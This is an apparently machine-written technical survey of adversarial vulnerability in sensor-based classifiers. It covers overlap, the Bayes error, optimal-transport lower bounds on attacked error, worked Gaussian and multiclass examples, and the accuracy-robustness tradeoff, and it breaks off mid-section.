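# Overlapping class distributions and adversarial vulnerability in sensor-based classification

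## The question and the terms it needs

A sensor-based classifier takes readings from an instrument such as a camera, radar or microphone and assigns the object being sensed to one of a fixed list of classes. Self-driving vehicles depend on many such classifiers. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) lists classifiers that process ultrasound, radar, GPS, lidar (ranging by laser) and camera signals. Many sensor-based classifiers make mistakes when somebody deliberately changes the input slightly. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example.

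Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested altered images using a phone camera. They used Inception v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into everyday categories. For each colour value in an image, they worked out which direction of change would raise the network's error and moved the value 16 steps in that direction, on a scale from 0 to 255. To a person, the change looks like faint noise, if it is visible at all. They printed the original and altered images, photographed the prints under ordinary indoor lighting, and gave the photographs to the network. It correctly labelled 79.8% of the photographed originals and 36.4% of the photographed altered images. In a separate demonstration, a phone app running a different network recognised a clean print as a washer but mislabelled the altered prints of the same picture.

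A failure like this has two possible explanations. Washers and other objects may produce such similar readings that no classifier could tell them apart once somebody interferes, or the readings may be distinct enough but this network's boundaries are badly placed. The second explanation seems more likely for the washer, since a person looking at the altered print still sees a washer. Few people could check a raw radar return in the same way, so other sensors need more careful treatment.

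Sensor classifiers may be vulnerable because the readings of different classes overlap. On this view, the weakness is therefore inherent, and only an additional independent sensor or a new set of classes can cure it. Published work mostly addresses the parts of this claim separately. Theorists have studied how overlap limits the best possible classifier, and engineers have studied fusion, which combines several sensors into one decision. The closest work on the definition of classes is *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025), which argues that some classification problems have no robust classifier because the classes themselves are ambiguous.

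### Overlap and the Bayes error

Take one sensor and two classes, A and B. The class-conditional distribution of A is the probability distribution of the sensor's readings given that the object belongs to A, and likewise for B. Write P for A's distribution and Q for B's. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of P(S) − Q(S) over all sets S of readings.

The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between A's and B's probabilities of producing a reading in the same set. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no readings in common. Overlap is 1 − TV(P, Q), the probability mass that the two distributions share.

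Overlap puts a limit on accuracy even when nobody tampers with anything. Suppose that objects of the two classes turn up equally often, and that a classifier answers "A" for readings in some set S and "B" for all others. It errs on A-objects whose readings fall outside S and on B-objects whose readings fall inside it, so its error rate is

½[1 − P(S)] + ½Q(S) = ½ − ½[P(S) − Q(S)].

The best S maximizes the last bracket, and the maximum is the total variation distance (TV). The lowest error rate any classifier can reach is therefore ½(1 − TV), or half the overlap. This is the Bayes error, and a classifier that reaches it is a Bayes classifier.

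Most of what follows uses a small example in which one sensor returns a single number. Readings from classes A and B follow normal distributions with means +2 and −2, both with standard deviation 1, and the classes are equally likely. The best rule is to answer "A" above zero and "B" below it. A reading from A falls below zero when noise moves it more than two standard deviations below its mean, which happens 2.3% of the time. Readings from B rise above zero equally often. So the Bayes error is 2.3% and the overlap is about 4.6%. No amount of training data or computing power will bring the error below 2.3% with this sensor and these classes.

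### What the attacker adds

The attacker's changes must be limited, because an attacker who can replace a reading entirely can defeat any classifier. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to a reading, measured in a stated norm (a rule for measuring the size of a change). The 16 steps in the phone-camera experiment are a budget in the maximum norm, which limits how much each colour value can change but not how many values can change.

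Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, give the formal version of the attack. An object of class y produces a reading x. The attacker sees both and may hand the classifier any reading x′ within distance ε of x. The classifier h fails on that object if even one permitted x′ leads to the wrong label. The attacked error of h is the share of objects on which it fails:

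attacked error of h = probability that some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has h(x′) ≠ y.

The minimum attacked error is the smallest attacked error over all classifiers. It depends only on the two distributions, the budget and the norm. Any attacked error above the minimum comes from the trained classifier, and better training could in principle remove it. Bhagoji and colleagues propose judging defences by comparing a defended model's attacked error with this minimum.

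Their argument rests on pairs of readings. Suppose that in the one-number example an A-object gives +0.3, a B-object gives −0.4, and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. The attacker can turn both readings into 0, and whatever label a classifier gives to 0, it gets one of the two objects wrong. Two readings from different classes form an indistinguishable pair if the attacker can turn them into the same reading. On a number line, this means they are no more than 2ε apart. With a budget of zero, the only indistinguishable pairs are identical readings, which is ordinary overlap. A positive budget adds pairs of readings that are close together, so in the example any positive budget raises the lowest reachable error above 2.3%. For the same reason, two classes that don't overlap can still have a positive minimum attacked error.

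A second common definition gives different results and is easily confused with the first. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, compare the classifier with a "ground truth" that gives each reading its most probable label, roughly as a human judge would. They count a changed reading as an adversarial example only if the ground truth still gives it the original label. In the one-number example, moving a reading from +0.3 to −0.2 changes both the ground-truth label and the classifier's label, so the result is not an adversarial example. The Bayes classifier in that example has no adversarial examples under this definition, whatever the budget, even though its attacked error grows with every increase in ε.

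Attacked error is the better measure for sensors. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian after someone alters the radar return, and the vehicle's mistake is just as dangerous if an ideal observer of the altered return would have made it too. The other definition serves the narrower purpose of isolating the mistakes that a better classifier would have avoided.

### Where overlap comes from

Sensor noise is the most familiar source of overlap. Thermal noise in the electronics and small variations in the surroundings make two measurements of the same object differ, which spreads each class-conditional distribution until the tails meet. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, give thermal noise as their example of uncertainty that people can describe with probabilities but cannot remove.

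Overlap also arises from information that the sensor never records. A colour camera does not measure temperature, and a sensor of limited resolution merges details that would distinguish two objects. In such cases, even a noiseless sensor would return the same reading for objects of different classes. Wang and colleagues point out that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is relative, because one researcher may be able to obtain information that another cannot. A Bayes error is likewise relative to a particular sensor and list of classes, so it will differ for another sensor measuring the same objects.

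Finally, the class definitions may leave some objects ambiguous. If the list contains "car" and "truck" but has no rule for pickups, two careful people may label the same pickup differently, and its readings will then belong to both distributions however good the instrument is. Labelling mistakes have a similar effect on a dataset, but that overlap is in the records, and the objects themselves may be distinct.

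The proposed remedies address different sources of overlap. A new sensor can help with noise if its own noise is independent of the first sensor's, and a second copy of the same instrument may be enough. Missing information calls for a different modality, or kind of sensing, such as thermal imaging alongside a camera. New class definitions can settle whether a pickup is a truck, which no sensor can do. They can also make the other two sources irrelevant by merging classes that the sensor confuses, but the system then loses a distinction that somebody may have needed.

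The case for adding a sensor as a defense against attack depends on the sensors not failing together. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* gives the common rationale that several modalities usually do not fail at the same time, particularly when the physical sensors are not coupled. This condition matters. *SoK* (2025), a review of interference with sensor hardware, notes that redundant sensors give no protection against electromagnetic interference conducted into the system, because the injected signal can spread to all of them. Systematic testing of some common sensor combinations is also recent. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which examines five algorithms, is to its authors' knowledge the first systematic evaluation of camera-radar fusion under attack.

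### What "inherent" can mean

People who call adversarial vulnerability inherent may have any of three claims in mind.

The strongest claim is that every classifier is vulnerable. For given distributions and a given budget, this means that the minimum attacked error is high. Kamberov's version of the claim uses human perception instead of a norm. It starts from a row of stimuli in which nobody can tell any one from its neighbour, although the two ends look different. Any classifier that uses two labels along the row must give different labels to some pair of neighbours. The argument proves that such a pair exists, but not how often an object will land near it, and for a working system the frequency matters more.

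A weaker claim is that the Bayes classifier is vulnerable. Its vulnerability may result from minimizing ordinary error, in which case a different classifier might have lower attacked error. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) calls a classifier that minimizes attacked error an "adversarial Bayes classifier", and shows by example that the same data can have several, with different ordinary error rates. In the one-number example, the threshold at zero minimizes both errors because the set-up is symmetric.

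A problem can also have several Bayes classifiers, some much more fragile than others. Petersen and Zech construct a case in which all natural readings lie along a line segment in a larger space, with one class on each half. Any boundary that crosses the segment at its midpoint labels every natural reading correctly, whatever its angle. If the boundary runs almost parallel to the segment, a tiny sideways step off the segment is enough to cross it, whereas a sideways step does not cross a perpendicular boundary. Both boundaries have zero ordinary error, and the data don't require choosing the fragile one.

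The weakest claim concerns the classifiers that training produces. Their vulnerability may be hard to remove in practice even if a robust classifier exists. Petersen and Zech prove that when training readings from opposite classes are separated by some distance, there is a neural network that labels all of them correctly and has no adversarial example within half the smallest such distance of any of them. The theorem covers only the training readings and does not guarantee that ordinary training would find this network.

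Researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to different causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes it to the data. Models respond to features that predict the class well but change under small perturbations, which makes vulnerability "also a property of the dataset". *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) also focuses on the data and proves that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples for certain classes of problems. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) derives the vulnerability from the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) attribute it to the model, particularly the standard cross-entropy training loss, which leaves networks unresponsive to changes that alter the class. In *Adversarial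 Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) attribute it to both training and data. Common training algorithms converge poorly in directions where the data vary little, and this makes models vulnerable when the classes are inseparable in the directions where the data vary a lot.

A weakness caused by the data is not necessarily inherent in the strongest sense. If it comes from features that are predictive but fragile, a classifier that ignored them might resist the attack but lose some ordinary accuracy. The weakness also isn't necessarily caused by overlap, since a feature can be fragile even when the two classes share no readings.

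### The digital signal and the physical scene

The definitions above all concern changes to a reading, which an attacker may not be able to make directly. Modas and colleagues separate on-signal attacks, which alter the data after the sensor has captured them, from physical attacks, which alter the environment. On-signal attacks require access to the inside of the system. A physical attacker changes the reading indirectly, through the sensor, by putting a sticker on a road sign, leaving an odd object on the road or pointing a laser at the camera.

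The step from scene to reading can undo most of an attack's effect. Kurakin and colleagues compared a one-step method with an iterative one, which adjusts the image repeatedly until the network assigns it to the class it had initially given the lowest probability. The iterative method reduced accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files, but after the images were printed and photographed, accuracy rose to 60.0%, against 71.1% for photographs of the unaltered originals. The one-step method was about as effective after printing and photographing as before, with accuracy of 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photographs. Each comparison used only about a hundred images, so small differences could be due to chance, but the rise from 1.0% to 60.0% is far too large for that.

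A budget can also exclude attacks that work in the physical world. Kurakin and colleagues contrast their method with that of Sharif and colleagues, who fooled face recognition by making large changes to only the pixels on a pair of spectacle frames. A limit of 16 steps per colour value would rule that attack out, even though a person can wear the frames. A minimum attacked error for a stated ε is therefore exact for an attacker who edits the signal within that limit. For an attacker who alters the scene, it can be too high or too low, because the camera will not capture some permitted changes and some practical ones lie outside the budget. Using several sensors complicates this further, because a single object in the scene may alter the readings of more than one of them.

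## The lowest error any classifier can reach under attack

Bhagoji and colleagues proved an exact formula for the lowest error any classifier can reach on two equally likely classes when an attacker can edit the signal within a stated budget. Their proof extends the argument about indistinguishable pairs to whole distributions.

### Pairing off the readings

Suppose a dataset contains three readings from class A, at −0.2, 0.6 and 2.5, and three from class B, at −2.4, −1.0 and 0.1. The attacker's budget is 0.5, so an A-reading and a B-reading form an indistinguishable pair if they are at most 1.0 apart. The three such pairs are −0.2 and −1.0, −0.2 and 0.1, and 0.6 and 0.1. Every classifier fails on at least one reading in each pair, but because the pairs share readings, two mistakes can cover all three. For example, a classifier that fails on −0.2 and 0.1 has failed on at least one reading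 in every pair.

A valid count uses each reading in at most one pair, and the best bound comes from the largest possible number of such pairs. Pairing −0.2 with −1.0 and 0.6 with 0.1 gives two separate pairs, so every classifier fails on at least two of the six objects. Starting with the closest pair, −0.2 and 0.1, leaves nothing else to pair, so it shows only that there is at least one mistake.

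A classifier can reach the bound on this dataset. If it answers "A" above −0.3 and "B" below, then under attack it errs only on the points −0.2 and 0.1. The minimum error under attack is therefore two in six, or one third.

The same agreement holds for every finite dataset, where Bhagoji and colleagues note that their theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory. If a line joins the two readings in every indistinguishable pair, the largest number of lines that share no endpoint equals the smallest number of readings that together touch every line. A classifier can accept errors on that smallest set of readings. No line joins any two of the remaining readings, so the attacker cannot make a remaining A-reading and a remaining B-reading identical, and the classifier can label them all correctly wherever the attacker moves them. With equal numbers of A- and B-readings,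 the minimum error under attack is half the fraction of readings that can be paired off.

### The transport theorem

A continuous distribution has no individual readings to count, so the pairing has to work with probability mass. A coupling is a way of drawing an A-reading and a B-reading together so that the A-readings still follow P and the B-readings still follow Q. Charge nothing for a pair that the attacker can make identical and 1 for any other pair. The optimal transport cost is the lowest average charge that any coupling achieves:

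C_ε(P, Q) = the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two readings are more than 2ε apart.

The name comes from the problem of reshaping one heap of earth into another as cheaply as possible. Here, moving earth by up to 2ε is free, and every longer move costs the same. C_ε is the share of the two classes that nobody can pair off, and Theorem 1 of Bhagoji and colleagues is

minimum attacked error = ½[1 − C_ε(P, Q)].

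With a budget of zero, only identical readings can be matched at zero cost, so C_ε is the total variation distance and the formula gives the Bayes error. With a positive budget, 1 − C_ε takes the place of overlap and can be called "overlap after perturbation". *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) shows that it equals the largest overlap an attacker can create by moving the readings of both classes within the budget.

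A second expression for the same cost resembles the definition of total variation distance. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, and Dohmatob reach it independently, and Pydi and Jog also give a simpler proof of the main formula. Suppose a classifier is to get every A-reading in some set S right, whatever the attacker does. It must answer "A" everywhere within ε of S, and it then fails on every B-reading within 2ε of S. Write S⁺ for S together with everything within 2ε of it. The attacked error is

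½[1 − P(S)] + ½Q(S⁺) = ½ − ½[P(S) − Q(S⁺)].

This is the same calculation that gives the Bayes error, but with a safety margin added around S. C_ε is the largest value of the last bracket over all closed sets S.

The theorem also covers attacks whose limits are not measured in a norm. For each reading, the set of altered readings the attacker may produce must be non-empty and closed, and it must not jump suddenly as the reading varies. Two readings are then indistinguishable if their sets share a member. For example, the attacker may be allowed to repaint a pair of spectacle frames in any colours but change nothing else in the picture.

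Preprocessing the same readings cannot reduce the error below this limit. A smoothing filter or denoising network combined with a classifier is still a function from a reading to a label, and so is a vote among several networks that receive the same reading. The theorem covers every such function, apart from mathematical oddities that nobody could build. Once the attacker has turned an A-reading and a B-reading into the same number, every later step receives identical input in the two cases. Adding a detector that can refuse to answer doesn't help either, if a refusal counts as a failure. Lowering the limit requires information from outside the reading, such as a reading from a second sensor.

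Keeping the classifier secret or randomizing its answers doesn't lower the minimum error. The attacker can work out the pairing from the two distributions and send the midpoint of each pair without knowing which classifier is in use. If the classifier answers "A" with probability p at that midpoint, it is right about the A-object with probability p and about the B-object with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of correct answers is still one per pair.

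Real classes are rarely equally common. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) handles unequal frequencies with "unbalanced" optimal transport, which can leave part of the more common class unpaired. If 90 readings in 100 come from vehicles and 10 from pedestrians, at most 10 separate vehicle-pedestrian pairs can be formed, so the minimum error under attack cannot exceed 10%. A classifier can always achieve 10% error by labelling every reading "vehicle", so a low overall error is weak evidence that pedestrians are safe.

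### Normal distributions

When both classes are normal, the transport problem reduces to a short calculation. Let A have mean μ and B have mean −μ, where μ is a vector with one entry for each number in the reading, and let both classes have the covariance matrix Σ. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

minimum attacked error = Φ(−α), where α = the smallest value of √[(μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)] over all shifts z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

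Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The number α is the distance from each class mean to the midpoint between the classes, in units of the noise, after the attacker moves the classes as close together as the budget allows.

The proof bounds the lowest possible error under attack from below and above. An attacker can subtract the same z from every A-reading and add it to every B-reading, which produces two normal distributions with means ±(μ − z). No classifier can do better than the Bayes error of these shifted distributions, and the attacker's best choice of z makes that error Φ(−α). For the upper bound, the proof uses a linear classifier, which outputs "A" when a weighted sum of the numbers in the reading is positive. The attacker can change that sum by only a limited amount, so the classifier's attacked error is easy to calculate, and convex duality shows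 that the best weights also give Φ(−α). The two bounds are equal, so a constant shift is an optimal attack and a linear classifier is an optimal defence.

In the one-number example, with means at ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula reduces to α = 2 − ε.

| Budget ε | Class means after the attack | Overlap after perturbation | Minimum attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2 | 4.6% | 2.3% |
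| 0.5 | ±1.5 | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| 1 | ±1 | 31.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 | both 0 | 100% | 50% |

An attacker who can move the reading by one standard deviation multiplies the unavoidable error by about seven. If the attacker can move it by two standard deviations, they can make the two class distributions identical, and the sensor's readings no longer help distinguish the classes.

The threshold at zero has the lowest possible error under attack at every budget in the table. Dohmatob warns against assuming that this is always true of the Bayes classifier, and in this example it stops being true at larger budgets. At ε = 3, the threshold misclassifies 84.1% of objects under attack, while a classifier that ignores the reading and always answers "A" misclassifies 50%.

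Readings with many numbers behave less simply. Suppose the attacker can change each number by up to ε and the noise in the different numbers is independent, with standard deviation σᵢ in the i-th. The best attack moves each class mean towards zero by ε, or all the way if the mean is closer than that, which gives

α² = Σᵢ max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)² / σᵢ².

Bhagoji and colleagues give this solution for the case where every number has the same amount of noise, and Dohmatob's appendix covers noise that differs from one number to another. If a number's class means lie within ε of zero, the attacker can remove all the information it carries about the class, however useful it was before the attack.

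Suppose a reading has one strong number, with class means of ±1.5, and 100 weak ones, with class means of ±0.2, all with a standard deviation of 1. Without an attack, α is 2.5 and the Bayes error is 0.6%, with the weak numbers supplying most of the evidence. An attack with a budget of 0.2 per number can move the class means of all 100 weak numbers to zero, so that only the strong number is informative. α then falls to 1.3, and the minimum attacked error is 9.7%. The Bayes classifier has an attacked error of 21.8%, because it still relies on the weak numbers, which now add only noise. The data and the budget account for 9.7 points of that error, and the choice of classifier accounts for the other 12.1. A classifier that uses only the strong number avoids those 12.1 points but is less accurate when there is no attack.

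These weak numbers are predictive but fragile features of the kind described in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Bhagoji and colleagues trace them to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the geometry of the noise. If the budget of 0.2 applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the norm would match the noise geometry. The same classifier would then be optimal at every budget up to the point where the classes merge, and the minimum error under attack would be only 1.1%. Calling a sensor's data inherently vulnerable therefore means little unless both the norm and the size of the budget are specified.

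All these figures assume that the designer knows the two distributions. Bhagoji and colleagues also study a learner who has to estimate μ from a limited number of labelled readings. Estimation error then adds to the error under attack, and more training data can reduce this added error.

### Overlap without vulnerability, and vulnerability without overlap

Ordinary overlap is neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack to do damage, as two simple cases show.

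Suppose first that readings fall into two tight clusters, one between −11 and −9 and the other between 9 and 11. Class A normally produces readings in the upper cluster and class B in the lower one, but someone has swapped the labels of a randomly chosen 10% of objects. The two class-conditional distributions then share 20% of their mass, and the Bayes error is 10%, over four times that of the normal example. An attacker with a budget of 5 still cannot raise this error. A threshold at zero fails on the mislabelled 10% with or without the attack, because the attacker cannot move any reading across zero. The pairing argument leads to the same result, because the mislabelled readings in each cluster already have partners there and a budget below 9 creates no new pairs between the clusters.

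A noiseless sensor that always returns 0 for class A and 0.2 for class B has a Bayes error of zero, because the two distributions don't overlap. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change both readings to 0.1, which raises the minimum attacked error to 50%. With a budget of 0.09, the attacker can't make the readings match, so the minimum attacked error stays at zero.

A sensor's ordinary error rate is thus a poor guide to its vulnerability. Mislabelled records can give a dataset a high Bayes error that no small attack will increase, while a sensor that makes no errors in ordinary use may separate its classes by a margin that an attacker can easily close. Vulnerability depends on how much the classes overlap after perturbation, which in turn depends on how much of one class lies within 2ε of the other.

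For a small budget ε, the attack adds an error of roughly ε times the density of readings at the threshold, averaged over the two classes. This is because, with a threshold at t, the attacker can cause misclassification of A-readings within ε above t and B-readings within ε below it. In the normal example, the density at the threshold is 0.054, so a budget of 0.1 adds about 0.54 percentage points to the Bayes error of 2.28%. The total is about 2.82%, compared with an exact value of 2.87%. At ε = 1, the approximation gives 7.7% but the exact value is 15.9%, because the density rises quickly on either side of the threshold.

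When a reading has more than one number, the decision boundary is a curve or surface, and for a small Euclidean budget ε the added error is about ε times the density summed along that boundary. A classifier is therefore more robust when its boundary passes through regions with few readings. Mathematicians have studied this small-budget case as a problem about the perimeter of the region that a classifier assigns to each class. The approximation also accounts for both counterexamples at small budgets, since neither has readings at the boundary. It does not predict the jump at 0.1 in the second counterexample, because the nearest readings are a short distance from the boundary.

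### Bounds from partial knowledge

Computing C_ε exactly requires the full distributions, which nobody has for a real sensor. Dohmatob notes that the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, which here is the number of values in each reading. He sees this as a problem for the attacker, who needs the same information to plan the best attack, but it is equally a problem for anyone trying to establish the limit.

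Dohmatob therefore derives lower bounds on the attacked error from a few summary facts about the distributions. He pairs readings that are at most ε apart instead of 2ε, so his bounds are valid but looser than necessary. In the one-number example at ε = 1, his pairing gives a lower bound of 6.7%, while the exact lowest error is 15.9%. The formulas below replace his ε with 2ε.

The simplest bound comes from considering only attacks that shift every reading in a class by the same amount, which an attacker can do without knowing the individual reading. Sliding one class's distribution towards the other by up to 2ε changes how much they overlap, and half of the largest overlap is a lower bound on every classifier's error under attack. For normal classes with the same covariance, this bound is exact, as the Gaussian theorem shows.

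Another bound uses the tails of the distributions. Suppose each class has a centre, the two centres are a distance D apart, and the probability that a reading lies more than t from its own centre is at most a(t). If an A-reading and a B-reading both lie within ε − D/2 of their centres, they are at most 2ε apart and the attacker can merge them. Pairing readings at random therefore works except with probability 2a(ε − D/2), so

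minimum attacked error ≥ ½ − a(ε − D/2), for ε ≥ D/2.

If only the average squared distance from the centre is known, call it v, a similar argument gives ½[1 − v/(ε − D/2)²].

Another bound requires only the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance possible when points from one class are paired with points from the other. In that pairing, at most a fraction W/(2ε) of the pairs can be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the average would exceed W. The minimum error under attack is therefore at least ½(1 − W/(2ε)). Pydi and Jog found this bound independently.

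These formulas are most informative when the attacker is strong. In the one-number example, D and W are both 4, so the tail, variance and Wasserstein bounds give nothing useful until the budget exceeds 2, when the exact error is already 50%. At ε = 4 they give 45.4%, 37.5% and 25% respectively. The Wasserstein bound is tighter when the classes mostly coincide. If B always reads 0 and A reads 0 nine times in ten and 4 otherwise, W is 0.4, and a budget of 1 gives a bound of 40% against an exact error of 45%. For the slight changes that most researchers mean by adversarial examples, a weak bound is no evidence that a sensor is safe.

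Dohmatob and Bhagoji et al. both contrast their approach with earlier work that derived adversarial examples from a classifier's ordinary mistakes. Such arguments don't apply to a classifier that makes no ordinary mistakes, but the transport bounds still do, as the sensor with readings at 0 and 0.2 shows.

### More than two classes

A vehicle has to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, cars, signs and other objects. With more than two classes, counting pairs is not enough, because an attacker may be able to turn readings from three or more classes into the same reading, and a classifier can then be right about only one of them.

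*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) sets out the general version, which García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim had earlier proved for the error rate. Each reading has a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the classifier names its class correctly under the worst permitted change. If the attacker can make one reading from each of several classes identical, the scores of those readings can add up to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities for the different classes add up to 1. The highest average score that meets all these constraints is the best attainable accuracy under attack, and subtracting it from 1 gives the minimum error under attack.

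Suppose there are three equally likely classes, each class always produces the same reading, and the three readings lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. With a budget below 0.5, the attacker cannot merge any two corners, so the minimum attacked error is zero. From 0.5 up to about 0.577, the attacker can merge any two corners but not all three. The constraints then allow each reading a score of one half, so the minimum attacked error is 50%. From 0.577 upwards, the attacker can move all three corners to the centre of the triangle, so the scores must add up to 1 and the error rises to 67%.

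A classifier has to answer at random to reach an attacked error of 50% in the middle range. If it always gives the same answer to the same reading, it can get at most one of the three classes right, so its attacked error is at least 67%. With two classes, randomness made no difference to the limit.

The number of constraints grows quickly with the number of classes, since any combination of classes may share a reading. One remedy is to keep only the smaller combinations, such as pairs. García Trillos and García Trillos note that the result is still a valid lower bound, though it may be too low. In the triangle, using only pairs gives 50% at every budget from 0.5 upwards. This is correct up to 0.577 and 17 points too low after that. In a trial with images of four handwritten digits, adding triples made little difference when the budget was small.

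The 2025 paper's main contribution concerns the loss function, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Most networks train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The paper shows that the lowest cross-entropy under attack can be found by keeping the same constraints and minimizing the average negative logarithm of the scores instead of the average error. In the triangle, it is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the attacker can merge only pairs, and 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) when the attacker can merge all three. The minimum attacked error is also a lower bound on the cross-entropy, but a looser one, at 0.50 and 0.67. Engineers who monitor cross-entropy during training can use the tighter bounds to judge how much further it could fall, but the number of objects the system will misclassify still depends on the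 error rate.

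## How much ordinary accuracy robustness costs when classes overlap

In the one-number example, robustness does not reduce ordinary accuracy for budgets up to 2, because the threshold at zero minimizes error both with and without an attack. But if one class has a wider spread or is less common, or if a reading contains several numbers that are not equally informative, the best classifier under attack usually makes more mistakes on untouched readings than the Bayes classifier does.

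### Why the two best classifiers differ

A Bayes classifier can treat each reading separately and name the class more likely to have produced it. A classifier under attack can't, because its label for one reading affects every object that the attacker can move there. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* works out the consequence for a sensor that returns one number. If a classifier answers "A" above a threshold t, raising t slightly adds failures under attack on A-readings near t + ε and removes failures on B-readings near t − ε. At the best threshold the two effects balance:

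p_A(t + ε) = p_B(t − ε),

where p_A and p_B are the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the frequency of its class. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary rule that the Bayes boundary lies where the two densities are equal. Several thresholds may satisfy the condition, so the designer still has to compare them with one another and with always giving the same answer.

Now suppose a sensor returns two numbers, a strong one with class means of ±2 and a weak one with class means of ±0.5. The noise in each is independent and has a standard deviation of 1, the classes are equally likely, and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.5. The Bayes classifier adds a quarter of the weak number to the strong one and labels the object "A" if the sum is positive. It errs on 2.0% of untouched objects and 7.3% of attacked ones. By the Gaussian theorem, the best attack moves the weak number's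 class means to zero, so the classifier with the lowest error under attack (the "robust optimum" below) ignores that number. The robust optimum errs on 2.3% of untouched objects and 6.7% of attacked ones.

The designer gives up 0.3 points of ordinary accuracy to gain 0.6 points under attack. As a compromise, halving the weight on the weak feature achieves about three quarters of that gain and loses only about a quarter as much ordinary accuracy.

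Other normal distributions give quite different prices:

| Example | ε | Ordinary error: Bayes | Ordinary error: robust optimum | Attacked error: Bayes | Attacked error: robust optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong and one weak number | 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| One strong number and 100 weak ones | 0.2 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| One number, same mean, standard deviations 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 25.8% | 28.5% | 39.7% | 36.0% |
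| One number, means ±2, class A is one object in ten | 1 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The example with 100 weak numbers comes from the Gaussian theorem, and its robust optimum loses six points of ordinary accuracy because the attacker can erase a large share of the evidence. Without an attack, α² is here the sum of the squared class means. The 100 weak numbers together contribute 4 of 6.25, or 64%, although each one is almost worthless alone. In the example with a single weak number, that number contributes only 0.25 of 4.25, or 6%.

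In the third row, classes A and B have the same mean, but B's readings are more spread out. The Bayes classifier labels readings between −1.57 and 1.57 as A, while the robust optimum labels those between −2.24 and 2.24 as A. Each edge moves by 0.67, which is more than the attacker's budget.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive robust optima for two and three normal classes and find that the tradeoff between ordinary and attacked accuracy becomes more severe as the classes become less balanced. In the last row, the threshold rises from 0.55 to 1.10 and overall ordinary error rises by only 0.7 points. But if class A is pedestrians, the share of unattacked pedestrians that the classifier misses rises from 7.3% to 18.4%. The robust optimum has fewer errors on the common class and more on the rare one because the attacked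 error counts all objects equally. A designer who cares more about pedestrians would have to give missed pedestrians extra weight.

### Choosing among equally robust classifiers

Robust classifiers can lose accuracy without gaining any robustness. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives an example with readings spread evenly from −1 to 1. A positive reading comes from class A three times in four, and any other reading comes from class A one time in four. Only a threshold of zero minimizes ordinary error. But for any attack budget ε up to one third, every threshold from −ε to ε gives the same, lowest possible attacked error. At ε = 0.2, that attacked error is 40%, while the ordinary error is 25% with the threshold at zero and 30% with it at −0.2 or 0.2. A designer who looks only at attacked error can therefore lose five percentage points of accuracy unnecessarily.

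The paper counts two robust optima as equivalent if every classifier between them is also a robust optimum, and it calls the robust optimum unique if all robust optima are equivalent. In this example, the robust optimum isn't unique at any positive budget, even though the Bayes classifier is unique. The paper also reports a follow-up result that, for data with a density, adversarial training with a convex loss reliably approaches the minimum attacked error only if the robust optimum is unique.

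For sensors that output a single number, there is also a general upper bound on the ordinary accuracy lost to robustness. Suppose the Bayes classifier and the robust optimum each answer "A" on M intervals, the corresponding endpoints differ by at most ε, and neither weighted density exceeds K. The robust optimum then has at most 4εMK more ordinary error. The bound is loose, allowing 30 points in the example above, where the true maximum is five. It also doesn't cover the tight and scattered classes in the table, because their boundaries move by more than ε.

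### A theorem on accuracy and sensitivity

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is nearly universal. In their model, the sensor returns one number, and a classifier is a set of boundary points that divide the number line into regions. They assume that the designer knows both class-conditional distributions. Their attacker shifts the parameters of these distributions, such as a mean or a standard deviation, rather than moving individual readings by up to a fixed amount. They define a classifier's sensitivity as the rate at which its accuracy changes when the most influential parameter changes.

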